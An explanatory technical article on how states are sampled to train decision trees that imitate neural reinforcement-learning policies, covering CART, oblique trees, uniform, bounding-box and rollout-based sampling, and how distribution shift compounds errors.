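# Choosing the states: how training data is sampled when a neural reinforcement-learning policy is turned into a decision tree

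## From a trained network to labelled data for a tree

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions and shifts towards those that bring more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network picks the actions. Such a network can balance a pole, fly a drone or play a video game very well, but its behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from reading them what it will do in a given situation. Proving properties of the network is also hard. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, call verifying safety properties of neural networks "typically very inefficient if not infeasible".

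Researchers train a simpler program, a decision tree, to imitate the network. A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. A person can follow a small tree by hand, and software can check a much larger one. The tree learns from examples, each of which pairs a situation with the action the network picks in it. The network will return an action for any situation, so researchers have to decide which situations to feed it. That choice affects how big the tree must be, how well it acts, and what one may conclude about the network from a tree that agrees with it.

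### A pole on a cart

*Cart Pole*, a standard test environment in the widely used software library Gymnasium, illustrates most of the terms. A pole is hinged to a cart that slides along a frictionless track. The hinge has no motor, so the only way to keep the pole up is to push the cart. The *state* consists of four numbers: the cart's position *x* and velocity *v*, and the pole's angle *θ* and angular velocity *ω*. There are two *actions*, push left and push right. The *reward* is 1 for every time step. Each episode starts with all four numbers drawn at random between −0.05 and 0.05, and ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed.

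Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* describes the loop that every such environment shares. The program picks an action, the environment moves to a new state and gives a reward, and this repeats until the episode ends. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state. The *return* is the total reward a policy collects in an episode, which for the pole is the number of steps it stays up, at most 500. A *rollout* is one run of a policy, recorded step by step. The *oracle* is the trained network whose actions the tree is to copy.

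The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the return one expects after taking that action once and following the oracle from then on. Bastani and colleagues write it, leaving out the time index, as

$$Q(s,a) = R(s) + \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,V(s'),$$

where $R(s)$ is the reward in state $s$, $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, and $V(s')$ is the return the oracle can expect from $s'$ onwards. When the pole is nearly upright the two actions have almost the same Q-value, because a good oracle undoes one wrong push at the next step. With the pole at 11 degrees and still falling, a wrong push may end the episode, and the gap between the Q-values is then most of the return that was still to come.

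The *state distribution* is how often each state occurs, either in a training sample or while a given policy is running. For a running policy, Bastani and colleagues define it as the probability of being in a state, averaged over the time steps of an episode. This distribution depends on the policy as well as the environment, so a clumsy policy and a skilled one controlling the same cart produce different distributions.

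### Growing a tree

The usual algorithm for fitting a tree is CART, short for Classification and Regression Trees. It produces *axis-parallel* trees, in which every test compares one feature with a threshold, such as "is *ω* at most −0.001?". The machine-learning library scikit-learn contains a version of it, and scikit-learn's *Decision Trees* sets out the procedure. All the labelled pairs start in one group. For each feature and each possible threshold, the algorithm divides the group in two and measures how mixed the actions are on either side. A common measure is the Gini impurity,

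$$H = \sum_k p_k(1-p_k),$$

where $p_k$ is the share of pairs in the group that carry action $k$. With two actions it is 0 for a pure group and 0.5 for an even mixture. The score of a split is the average impurity of the two sides, weighted by the number of pairs on each:

$$G = \frac{n_{\text{left}}}{n}H_{\text{left}} + \frac{n_{\text{right}}}{n}H_{\text{right}}.$$

CART takes the split with the lowest score and repeats the search within each of the two resulting groups. It stops splitting a group when all its states have the same action or the tree has reached its permitted depth, then labels each final group, or leaf, with its most common action. Sampling affects the choice of splits through the counts in that formula. A state that appears a thousand times in the data has a thousand times as much weight in setting the threshold as a state that appears once.

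The search is greedy: it never goes back to an earlier split, so it need not find the best tree of a given size.

*Depth* is the largest number of tests between the top of the tree and a leaf. A tree of depth *d* has at most 2<sup>*d*</sup> leaves, and each further level doubles the number of pairs needed to fill it. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves, so a person can read all of it. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, used depth 15 for a group of simulated drones. A tree that deep could have 32,768 leaves, but theirs had about 1,800 per drone. Few people would read a tree that size in full, but they wanted it for a model checker, a program that computes the probability of events such as collisions.

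In *Sample-based Rule Extraction for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues fit a depth-3 CART tree to a network trained on the pole task. The tree is easy to read and simplifies to a short rule. If the pole is turning slowly (*ω* between −0.08 and 0.08), the rule is to push towards the side it leans to; if it is turning faster, the rule is to push in the direction it is turning. When they wrote this rule out by hand and ran it, it scored a perfect 200 on the older, 200-step version of the task and 499 on the 500-step version.

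An *oblique* tree tests a weighted sum of features instead of a single one. For the same pole, Engelhardt and colleagues found an oblique tree with only one test that also scored a perfect 200: push left if

$$2.788x - 1.843v + 41.16\theta + 1.870\omega < -0.0080,$$

and right otherwise. This is much shorter than the depth-3 tree and harder to understand, since it adds a position to an angle to two velocities. Geometrically, an axis-parallel test cuts the state space with a line or plane at right angles to one axis, while an oblique test may cut at any slant. Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg, in *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees*, point out that an axis-parallel tree has to imitate a slanted boundary with a staircase, and a finer staircase needs more leaves.

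Oblique splits are harder to search for than axis-parallel ones. With *n* pairs and *d* features there are only *n·d* axis-parallel splits, so CART can try them all. Murthy and colleagues put the number of oblique splits at up to 2<sup>*d*</sup> times the number of ways of choosing *d* pairs out of *n*. For 30,000 pairs and the pole's four features, that is 120,000 axis-parallel splits and up to roughly 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> oblique ones. Finding the oblique split with the fewest misclassified examples is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general, and oblique learners use approximations. *Oblique Predictive Clustering Trees* (Stepišnik and Kocev, 2020) describes two, and its learner produced the one-test rule above. The first divides the examples into two groups by their labels, ignoring the features, and then looks for the plane that best reproduces this grouping. The second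 starts from a random plane and moves it by gradient descent, letting each example belong partly to both sides so that the impurity changes smoothly.

Oblique trees sometimes need more depth than axis-parallel ones. On MountainCar, where a car with a weak engine has to rock itself out of a valley, Engelhardt and colleagues' CART trees matched a hand-written policy at depth 3, while their oblique trees did so only from depth 6 on. Every axis-parallel tree is also an oblique tree, so an oblique tree of depth 3 could have matched the policy too, but the approximate search probably failed to find it. To address this, a follow-up, *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models* (2023), grows ten oblique trees each time and keeps the one with the highest return.

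### Pick states, ask the oracle, fit the tree

The procedure is to pick a set of states, record the oracle's action in each, and fit a tree to the resulting labelled pairs. For their drones, for example, Farooq and Iqbal took 100,000 pairs from 1,000 episodes and fitted a CART tree for each drone. They then compared tree and network on 20,000 pairs they had held back, and the two gave the same action in 97.9% of them.

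Methods label the states and fit the tree in much the same way, and differ mostly in how they choose the states. *ReShap* (2026) uses every state the trained network visits during its own episodes. *ORCAID* (2026) also starts with visited states, but then clusters them and generates new states by adding random noise to the cluster centres. No recording contains these new states, so researchers have to query the network for its actions there.

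Sometimes the network itself is unavailable, and one has only logs of the states and actions recorded while it ran. Researchers in imitation learning call this the offline setting, and *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) describes its dominant method, behaviour cloning, as ordinary supervised prediction on the recorded pairs. Whoever made the recording has already chosen the states, so one can only drop some of them or give some more weight.

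With access to the network as a function, one can feed it any state, including states that no episode has reached, and read off the action. *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees* distinguishes its own methods by whether they need this access. The one that learns from the network's episodes can work from historical data alone, while the others need the network's action at states that are not known in advance.

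One can label any state without running the environment, but one needs a real or simulated environment to find out where a half-finished tree would steer the cart, or to measure the tree's return. *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees* uses the environment even with its log-based method, because it runs ten trees and keeps the one with the highest return.

These kinds of access take different amounts of time. Labelling a state takes one pass through the network. For the MountainCar network in the 2023 paper, that is about 67,000 multiplications, which a computer does almost instantly. Many of the methods descend from imitation learning, where labels sometimes came from people. In one experiment by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, the expert was a person playing a kart-racing game, so every label took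 up that person's time. When the oracle is a network, running the environment is more likely to be the slow part. *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees* reports that most of its computing time went on running trees through evaluation episodes, even though the problems were small simulations. On a physical robot, each step also takes real time and may break something.

### What the tree minimises

Let μ be the distribution from which the training states come, π* the oracle and *T* a tree. The error that the fit tries to make small is the probability that the two disagree on a state drawn from μ:

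$$\mathrm{err}_\mu(T) = \Pr_{s\sim\mu}\left[\,T(s)\neq\pi^*(s)\,\right].$$

*Fidelity* is one minus this number, so a fidelity figure has no definite meaning until one knows the distribution behind it. All disagreements count the same here, including those that hardly change the return. (CART does not minimise the error directly. It lowers the impurity one split at a time, which usually lowers the error as well.)

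Ross and colleagues describe the traditional version of this objective, which draws states from the expert's distribution, and argue for another, which draws them from the distribution the learner produces when it acts. The second version is awkward to work with because its distribution depends on the policy being learned, and one can sample it only by running that policy. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the states a tree was trained on and the states it encounters when it acts.

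How much the choice of μ matters depends on whether some tree of the permitted depth can copy the oracle exactly. If one can, it has zero error under every μ, so sampling matters only through which states it covers. In states the sample misses, the fitted tree's action may differ from the oracle's. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves something similar for other kinds of model. For a large set of problems in which the model can represent the truth, ordinary fitting on the training distribution alone also gives the best predictor for a different test distribution. The training distribution still appears in the error bound, but it affects only how many samples are needed, not the answer they converge to. CART can still miss an exact copy when one exists, because its search is greedy.

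A tree is unlikely to copy a network exactly. If the network's boundary between "left" and "right" runs at a slant through two features, no axis-parallel tree of finite depth can reproduce it. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) calls it impractical to assume that the learner's class contains the expert, and studies the case where it does not. How closely a tree can match the network depends on its features as well as its depth. Farooq and Iqbal's trees reached 78.2% accuracy on the drones' raw observations and 97.9% with hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target.

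If no permitted tree matches the oracle exactly, every tree makes mistakes somewhere, and the sampling distribution determines where. For example, suppose the state is a single number between 0 and 1. The oracle goes right below 0.2, left from 0.2 to 0.6, and right again above 0.6. The tree may have only one split, so it can represent only one of the two boundaries.

Under uniform sampling, the three regions hold 20%, 40% and 40% of the states, and the best split is at 0.6. With "left" below and "right" above, that split is wrong only on the bottom region, so its error is 0.2. A split at 0.2 leaves equal amounts of "left" and "right" above it, so its error is 0.4 whichever action the upper leaf gets.

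Now suppose the sample comes from rollouts of a policy that spends most of its time at low values, so that the regions hold 70%, 20% and 10% of the sample. A split at 0.2, with "right" below and "left" above, is wrong only on the top region, so its error is 0.1. A split at 0.6 has an error of at least 0.2. The best split has moved to 0.2, though the oracle is the same and every label is correct. Minimizing Gini impurity gives the same two thresholds, so CART would choose them too.

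Each tree does badly on the other's states:

| Tree | Error on the uniform sample | Error on the 70/20/10 sample |
|---|---|---|
| left below 0.6, right above | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| right below 0.2, left above | 0.4 | 0.1 |

A second split removes the conflict, because the tree can then draw both boundaries. Training on either sample will produce them, provided the sample contains enough states from all three regions.

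Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, prove the general point for kernel ridge regression, a method that fits smooth curves. When the model cannot represent the true function, more data brings the fit closer to the best approximation *for the training distribution*, which generally differs from the best one for the test distribution. The remedy they study carries over to trees, although their theorem does not cover them. Each example is weighted by its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the sampled one. In the invented example, someone with uniform data who wanted the tree for the 70/20/10 distribution would give the pairs in the three regions weights of 3.5, 0.5 and 0.25, and the best split would move from 0.6 to 0.2. This requires knowing the target distribution,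 at least roughly, and having some pairs from every region it covers, since a region with no pairs has nothing to weight.

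## Sampling evenly over the state space

Uniform sampling picks states evenly over a region, regardless of how often any policy visits them. The simplest version is a *grid*, which takes *k* equally spaced values for each feature and queries the oracle at every combination. For the pole, ten values each of *x*, *v*, *θ* and *ω* give 10,000 states. *Uniform random sampling* draws each feature independently, with every value in its range equally likely, and can stop after any number of states. Both versions need a region with definite limits, but neither requires running the environment.

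*Bounding-box sampling* takes those limits from the oracle's rollouts. *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models* introduced it after trees trained on rollouts alone had failed on Pendulum, a task in which a motor has to swing a pendulum up and hold it there. The method runs the oracle for some episodes and records, for each feature *i*, the lowest value $L_i$, the highest value $U_i$ and the interquartile range $\mathrm{IQR}_i$, which is the width of the interval that holds the middle half of the values. It then draws states uniformly from a box whose side for feature *i* is

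$$[\,L_i - 1.5\,\mathrm{IQR}_i,\;\; U_i + 1.5\,\mathrm{IQR}_i\,].$$

If a side of the box would extend past the environment's limits, it stops at the limit. Suppose the pole's angle ranged from −0.10 to 0.10 during the rollouts, with the middle half of the values between −0.02 and 0.02. The interquartile range is then 0.04, and the box runs from −0.16 to 0.16. In the paper's experiments, the oracle labelled 30,000 states from such a box, and the researchers fitted oblique trees to the labelled states.

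The interquartile range cannot exceed the full range, so the range the oracle visited makes up at least a quarter of every side of the box. That share is 40% if the visits are spread evenly over their range, and higher if they cluster.

*ORCAID* rejects random sampling of the state space because "it scales poorly with dimension", and samples around visited states instead. If dimension is the only problem, sampling evenly should work in small state spaces and fail in large ones.

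### A maze with 400 cells

Uniform sampling suits a very small state space. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, used it in a maze of 20 by 20 cells, some of them walls. They were studying which kinds of tree people find easiest to follow, so they wanted trees that reproduced a policy almost perfectly. The state is the agent's horizontal and vertical position, and the agent can step in four directions or stay put. For each policy, they drew 10,000 states uniformly at random, trained a CART tree of unlimited depth on 90% of them and tested it on the rest. They kept only policies whose trees reached a test accuracy of at least 0.99.

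That threshold was easy to pass. The maze has at most 400 cells, so each appears on average about 22 times or more among the 9,000 training states, and the chance that any cell is missing is below one in ten million. Uniform sampling here therefore amounts to listing every state. The test states almost certainly appear in the training data, and a tree of unlimited depth can store the right action for each. The policies were also easy to copy, since they were randomly generated logical rules rather than neural networks, and the trees in the study had between four and ten leaves.

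A complete list of states is not always enough if the tree has to stay small, because it counts rare states as much as common ones. *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (2026) deals with this by weighting the states. It computes when a language-model service should lower the quality of its answers, with three variables describing the system's state. The oracle is the solution of a dynamic program, which finds the best action at every grid state, so there is no network to query. The same calculation gives the share of time the system spends in each state, and CART uses those shares as weights. This is the reweighting from the one-split example above, and it works because the grid covers every state and the target distribution is known.

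### How many points a grid needs

A grid with *k* values per feature has *k*<sup>*d*</sup> points in *d* dimensions. Ten values per feature give 100 points in two dimensions, 10,000 in four and 100 million in eight. An ordinary computer can still label 100 million states with a small network. For the 17 features of Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot, a ten-value grid has 10<sup>17</sup> points, and labelling them at a billion per second would take three years.

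Ten values per feature may also be too few. Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis (2008), in *Algorithms and Bounds for Rollout Sampling Approximate Policy Iteration*, work out how fine a grid has to be. They label each grid point with the action that has the highest Q-value there, and let the policy copy the label of the nearest grid point. They scale every feature to run from 0 to 1 and assume that Q-values change smoothly from state to state:

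$$|Q(s,a)-Q(s',a)| \le \tfrac{L}{2}\,\lVert s-s'\rVert^{\alpha},$$

where the distance is the largest difference in any one feature, and *L* and *α* are constants no greater than 1. With *n* grid points, the nearest one is at most $1/(2n^{1/d})$ away. The Q-value of the copied action then falls short of the best by at most

$$\varepsilon = L\left(\frac{1}{2n^{1/d}}\right)^{\alpha},$$

and solving for *n* gives the number of points that keeps the shortfall to ε:

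$$n = \left(\tfrac12\,(L/\varepsilon)^{1/\alpha}\right)^{d}.$$

With *L* = *α* = 1 and ε = 0.05, this is exactly 10<sup>*d*</sup>. Halving the permitted shortfall multiplies the number of points by 2<sup>*d*</sup>, which is 4 in two dimensions and 256 in eight.

The count applies to grids, and other sampling methods can avoid it. Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis write that the dependence on *d* is "only due to the use of a grid". Their policy treats every grid point separately, so a label at one point carries no information about the next cell. A shallow tree has only a few tests, and every labelled pair in a group helps to place the threshold that divides the group. A grid also wastes points when the data is used to train a tree. The 100 million points in eight dimensions contain only ten distinct values of each feature, so CART can choose from only nine thresholds per feature. A random sample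 of 30,000 states has 30,000 different values of each continuous feature, which gives CART 29,999 possible thresholds.

### Random states and visited states

For random samples, the number of dimensions hardly affects how well a shallow tree does *on the region it was sampled from*. Take axis-parallel trees of depth 3 with two actions, and allow 100 thresholds per feature. Each tree has seven tests and eight leaves, so there are at most $(100d)^7\cdot 2^8$ of them. A tree that disagrees with the oracle on a share ε of the region has a chance of $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ of agreeing with it on all of *n* random states. Adding up these chances over all the bad trees shows that, with 99% probability, any tree that matches the oracle on the whole sample has an error over the region of at most

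$$\frac{7\ln(100d)+8\ln 2+\ln 100}{n}.$$

For 30,000 states this is 0.16% in two dimensions and 0.19% in eight. If no tree matches the whole sample, a similar calculation shows that the error on the sample is within about three percentage points of the error over the region, in both two and eight dimensions.

The trouble is that the tree will act on visited states, which may make up a tiny part of the region. Let μ be the uniform distribution and ν the distribution of the states that matter, for instance those the oracle visits. Then

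$$\mathrm{err}_\nu(T)\;\le\;\max_s\frac{\nu(s)}{\mu(s)}\;\cdot\;\mathrm{err}_\mu(T).$$

The error is the total probability of the states on which the tree and the oracle disagree. Changing the distribution from μ to ν multiplies that probability by at most the largest ratio of ν's density to μ's. The error increases by this full factor if all the disagreements lie where the ratio is largest.

Suppose the visited states are spread evenly over a smaller box that covers 30% of each feature's range. With *d* features, that box fills 0.3<sup>*d*</sup> of the region, so the density ratio of visited states to uniform samples inside it is 1/0.3<sup>*d*</sup>.

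| Features | Grid points at ten values each | Visited share of the region | Samples there, out of 30,000 | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 9% | 2,700 | 11 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.81% | 243 | 123 |
| 8 | 100,000,000 | 0.0066% | 2 | 15,242 |

In two dimensions, an error of 0.16% over the region can become at most 1.8% on visited states, which is still small. In eight dimensions, the bound is far above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. A tree could take the wrong action in every visited state and still have a fidelity of 99.993% on uniform samples. About one in seven samples of 30,000 states would contain no visited state. Weighting cannot fix this, because only about two pairs per sample would have a weight above zero.

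Real visits are also less even than in this example. In *Putting the Iterative Training of Decision Trees to the Test*, Engelhardt, Meinen and colleagues (2024) used a real pendulum on a motorised cart and report that a good network's episodes cover "only a very narrow region of the state space". In their 92 episodes, the pendulum took a median of 151 of the 1,000 steps to first come nearly to rest within five degrees of upright. If it then stayed there, about 85% of the visited states would lie in one thirty-sixth of the range of angles. That would give a density ratio of about 30 from the angle alone.

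### The states a network can reach

The visited states may lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the state space, just as the surface of a cylinder is two-dimensional but sits in three-dimensional space. A smooth surface like this, of any dimension, is called a *manifold*. In *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces*, Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, the states a neural policy reaches concentrate near a manifold with at most $2d_a+1$ dimensions, where $d_a$ is the number of action components (for example, one for each motor of a robot). This bound does not depend on the number of state features.

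The result concerns systems whose state changes at the rate

$$\dot s = g(s)+\sum_{i=1}^{d_a} h_i(s)\,a_i .$$

Here $g$ is the drift, or how the state would change with all actions at zero, and $h_i$ is the direction in which action component *i* pushes the state. Over a short time, each component moves the state along $h_i$ and, to a smaller extent, along a second direction that comes from how $h_i$ changes with the state. Together with the drift, this gives $2d_a + 1$ directions. A single deterministic policy from a single starting state traces only a curve, but the manifold has to allow for all the policies that random starting weights and training might produce.

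The proof relies on strong assumptions. Transitions are deterministic, and time and actions are continuous. The policy network is linear in its weights and has one hidden layer, whose width goes to infinity. Training takes ever smaller steps and uses the true gradients of the Q-values, which in practice have to be estimated. The result also covers only a short time from one fixed state, with an error that grows as the cube of that time. A whole episode, or a set of episodes from many starting states, may spread over more dimensions.

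Tiwari and colleagues also tested the bound on networks of finite width. They trained policies on four simulated robots, sampled states from the runs and estimated the dimension of the sample. All four estimates were below $2d_a+1$, and far below the number of state features. They then used an artificial system that has one action component and can be steered to any state. They varied its number of state features from 3 to 10 and sampled 1,000 policies for each. The estimated dimension stayed at 3 or below.

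If the theory holds over whole episodes, even fewer uniform samples fall near reachable states than the table suggests. Half Cheetah has 17 features and 6 action components, so the theory limits the reachable set to 13 dimensions, at least four fewer than the full state space. A layer around that set that is a tenth of the full range thick in each of four missing directions would hold roughly one ten-thousandth of the sampled region, or about three samples out of 30,000.

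The bound does not help with small tasks. The continuous version of MountainCar has two features and one action component, so a limit of three dimensions excludes nothing. The theorem does not cover tasks with a fixed list of actions, such as Cart Pole. It also does not cover trees, because a tree that jumps from one action to another is not a smooth policy, and its mistakes may take it off the manifold.

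### Missing limits and impossible states

One problem with even sampling, which can arise in any number of dimensions, is that a feature may have no limits. In this environment, the cart's velocity and the pole's angular velocity can take any value, and no distribution is uniform over an infinite range. Someone therefore has to choose cut-offs, which determine how much of the sample is useful. If the oracle keeps both velocities between −1 and 1 but the sample covers −10 to 10 for each, only one state in a hundred has both velocities in the oracle's range.

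Official limits can also be too wide. Cart Pole's declared range is ±4.8 for the position and ±0.42 radians, or 24 degrees, for the angle, but an episode ends when either passes half its limit. In a uniform sample over the declared ranges, the episode would therefore already be over in three quarters of the states. Bounding-box sampling avoids both problems by taking its limits from rollouts. But it uses the lowest and highest values, so a single unusual episode can widen the box.

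Another problem is that features may depend on each other. Pendulum describes its angle by two features, cos *θ* and sin *θ*, whose squares must add up to 1. The possible pairs form a circle, which has no area, so a random point in the square around it has no chance of matching an angle. *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees* solved this by sampling *θ* and computing both features from it. Narayanan and colleagues similarly sampled the position in their maze and computed from it their trees' four extra features, which record whether a wall blocks each direction.

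This remedy requires knowing the constraint, and some constraints are harder to notice. In LunarLander, where a spacecraft has to land gently, two features record whether each leg is touching the ground. Sampling each feature independently can produce a state in which a leg touches the ground while the spacecraft is high above it. *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees* reports that bounding-box sampling still worked when some of the states were impossible, but warns that such states may make the tree worse. It cites them as one of the main reasons for developing a method that samples from the tree's own runs.

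Impossible states also make it harder to draw conclusions about the network. The network will return an action for a pendulum with cos *θ* = sin *θ* = 1, but no pendulum can be in that state. In *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022) point out that when an explanation method changes a network's inputs and observes its output, unrealistic inputs lead to predictions that do not fairly represent the network.

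### What the oracle does where it never goes

Possible states can also give the tree bad training data if the oracle never visits them. Reinforcement learning corrects the oracle's actions using the rewards that follow, and most of those rewards come from states it encounters. In other states, its action may be little more than a side effect of training.

MountainCar shows this clearly because it has only two features, position and velocity, so a coloured map can show the network's action at every point. *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees* includes such maps and marks the states visited in 100 episodes. The network's map is needlessly complicated. It has patches in one corner where the network does not accelerate and a large area in the opposite corner where it accelerates to the right, but the network's episodes never enter either region.

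Bounding-box sampling draws states from the second area and trains the tree on the actions there. The paper calls these actions "wrong" and attributes the poor results of shallow trees on this task to them. As in the one-split example, a tree with few leaves can represent only a few boundaries, and a boundary around an area that no episode reaches uses up a test without improving the return. A deeper tree has room for both that boundary and the useful ones. Trees trained on bounding-box samples solved MountainCar only at depth 5 or more.

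In the same paper, training on states that the oracle or earlier trees had visited produced a far simpler tree, an oblique one that solves the task with a single test. Its map has two regions separated by a straight line, and its return is slightly better than the network's. A larger uniform sample would not have closed the gap between the two trees, because it would have contained the same proportion of labels from the unvisited corner.

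Whether those labels are errors depends on what the tree is for. The network does accelerate right in that corner. Someone who wants to know how the network would behave after an unexpected push may want the tree to include that behavior, but someone who wants a small tree that drives the car does not want it included.

### Eight dimensions can be easier than two

On LunarLander, which has eight features, bounding-box sampling produced an oblique tree of depth 2 that solved the task. This was a better result than on MountainCar, which has only two features. The method did worst on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum with six features, where no tree up to depth 10 succeeded. These results suggest that the number of features alone does not determine how well bounding-box sampling works.

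They are compatible with the density-ratio bound, because it describes the worst case, which occurs only when all of a tree's mistakes fall among the visited states. A tree may also be right in a region with hardly any samples. If one slanted plane separates two of the oracle's actions across the whole box, samples far from any visited state help place that plane just as well as nearby ones. An oblique tree of depth 2 on eight features has only 31 adjustable numbers, and 30,000 labelled pairs are plenty to set them.

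So the success on LunarLander probably means that the network's behaviour is simple over most of the box and follows the same pattern inside and outside the visited states, whereas in MountainCar the pattern changes outside them. The impossible leg contacts may also have done little harm, since removing the two leg features from the tests of a depth-2 LunarLander tree, trained by another method, hardly changed its return.

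The evidence is thin, though. The comparison uses one trained network per task, and another network for MountainCar might have no odd corner. Keeping the best of ten trees each time also hides some of the failures. Acrobot has two angles, each given as a cosine and a sine, so its failure might come from impossible states, the number of dimensions or something else.

In a more realistic task, Gjærum and colleagues wanted to explain a network that steers a simulated ship to its berth from up to 400 metres away. The state has nine features, and the network sets three thruster forces and two thruster angles. They used a *linear model tree*, which has a linear formula in each leaf instead of a fixed action. They first sampled the feature space at random to build a dataset. They then let the tree steer the ship and took further samples from the episodes in which it failed.

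They describe getting a balanced dataset as the most important and most challenging part of the work. They explain that the number of samples an area needs depends on how far the network's behaviour there is from linear, which sampling evenly does not take into account. *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (2022), a companion paper, repeated the sampling and tree-building in the same way, and its final tree came from the ninth round.

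## States visited by the trained network

The simplest alternative to sampling a region evenly is to run the oracle and record the states it visits. Engelhardt and colleagues train a network, run it for a fixed number of episodes, log the state and action at every step, and fit a tree to the log. The training distribution μ is then the oracle's state distribution. This method doesn't require choosing limits for the features or querying the network at extra states, so old logs are enough even if the network is gone. The actions can come from any kind of policy, and Engelhardt and colleagues also fitted trees to hand-written rules.

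Recorded states avoid several problems of sampling from a bounding box. Every recorded state occurred, so the sample contains no pendulum with cos *θ* = sin *θ* = 1 and no spacecraft that is both in mid-air and touching the ground. The states also come from the oracle's state distribution. If ν is that distribution, the density ratio ν/μ is 1 everywhere, regardless of the number of features. The error on held-back recordings directly estimates the tree's error on the oracle's states.

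That estimate is sound only if the test set consists of whole episodes held out from training. The pole hardly moves from one step to the next, so a random split of the pairs puts near-copies of the training states into the test set. For the same reason, ten episodes of 500 steps usually contain less information than 5,000 independent states. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* points out that in the worst case, adding more episodes improves the fit but making them longer does not.

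The method works well on easy tasks. For MountainCar, Engelhardt and colleagues' depth-3 CART trees had an average return of −105, compared with −101 for the network. In the version with continuous acceleration, the trees scored 91.1 and the network 91.4.

### Repeated states and missing ones

A network that has learned to balance a pole keeps it upright, so recordings of the network consist mostly of states in which the pole is upright. Dhebar, Deb and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees*, fitted trees with curved boundaries to 10,000 recorded state–action pairs per task. They rescaled the pole's angle from a range of −0.05 to 0.10 radians, presumably the lowest and highest values in their recordings. A tilt ends the episode only when it reaches 0.21 radians, so the data probably included no states in which the pole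 had tilted even halfway to failure.

CART computes impurity from counts of training pairs, so states that are repeated often have more influence on its splits. If nine tenths of the pairs come from nearly upright poles, splits that distinguish tiny wobbles lower the impurity more than splits that separate dangerous states. A shallow tree has few splits, and it may use most of them on nearly upright states, where the choice of action matters least.

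Failures can also be repetitive. In *Boolean Decision Rules for Reinforcement Learning Policy Summarisation*, McCarthy, Nair and colleagues (2022) recorded 1,500 episodes of agents crossing a small grid with lava in it, and fitted if-then rules to the log. The agents reached the goal in 97% of the episodes, and in the rest they stepped into the lava or got stuck until time ran out. Stepping into the lava ends the episode, so it adds only one wrong action to the data, while an agent stuck at a wall can add the same state-action pair many times. This may be why the rule "turn if there is lava ahead" matched the agents in 99% of the cases it covered, but "turn if there is a wall ahead" matched them in only 58%.

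The other defect is that recordings omit the states the network has learned to avoid. In Pendulum, episodes start at any angle but with low angular velocity, and the network swings the pendulum up and stops it at the top. The pendulum almost never passes the top at speed, so that part of Engelhardt and colleagues' plot is blank. Their depth-3 trees often let it pass the top at speed, where they had no training data and so never learned to brake. The CART trees scored −1,241 on average, against −154 for the network.

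Engelhardt and colleagues instead suspect that a small tree may be unable to copy the network's torque, which varies in a complicated way with the state. Deeper trees trained on the same kind of data came closer to the network's return, which supports this explanation. Both causes may well contribute. The tree may be too small to avoid the first mistake, and then unable to correct it because the training data lack the states that follow.

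A gap in the training data is harmless if the tree happens to act correctly there. Dhebar and colleagues' decision trees for pole balancing kept the pole up in every test episode when trained on at least 1,000 pairs, even though the training data covered only a narrow range of angles. A rule such as "push towards the side the pole leans to" works at 0.15 radians as well as at 0.05.

### How small errors compound

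Distribution shift can make a tree with a low error rate on the oracle's states perform very badly. To quantify this, from here on let *T* be the number of steps in an episode, $\hat\pi$ the tree, and $J$ the expected return. Each step gives a reward between 0 and 1. Let $e_t$ be the probability that the tree and the oracle disagree on the state the *oracle* is in at step *t*, and let *e* be the average of $e_t$ over the *T* steps.

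Start the tree and the oracle in the same state and let the same chance events happen to both. Until they first disagree, they take the same actions and pass through the same states. The first disagreement therefore happens in a state from the oracle's own episode, and the probability that it comes at step *t* is at most $e_t$. After that, the error rate on the oracle's states gives no information about the tree, because the tree may be somewhere the oracle never goes. In the worst case it earns nothing more and loses all $T-t+1$ remaining rewards. Adding up over all steps gives

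$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t\;=\;eT^2.$$

If the error rate is the same at every step, the middle sum is $eT(T+1)/2$, or about half of $eT^2$. For the pole, with 500 steps and one error per thousand steps, the lost return is about 125 steps. If each mistake lost only one step's reward, the total loss would be half a step.

Suppose a car earns a reward of 1 for each second on the road, and a wrong turn puts it in a ditch. From the ditch, the oracle would drive straight back onto the road. But the oracle never enters the ditch, so its log contains no ditch states, and a tree trained on the log may stay in the ditch until the end of the episode. If the tree takes a wrong turn with a small probability *e* each second, it loses about $eT^2/2$ in reward over an episode of $T$ seconds. One labelled pair from the ditch could be enough to reduce this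 loss to about $eT$.

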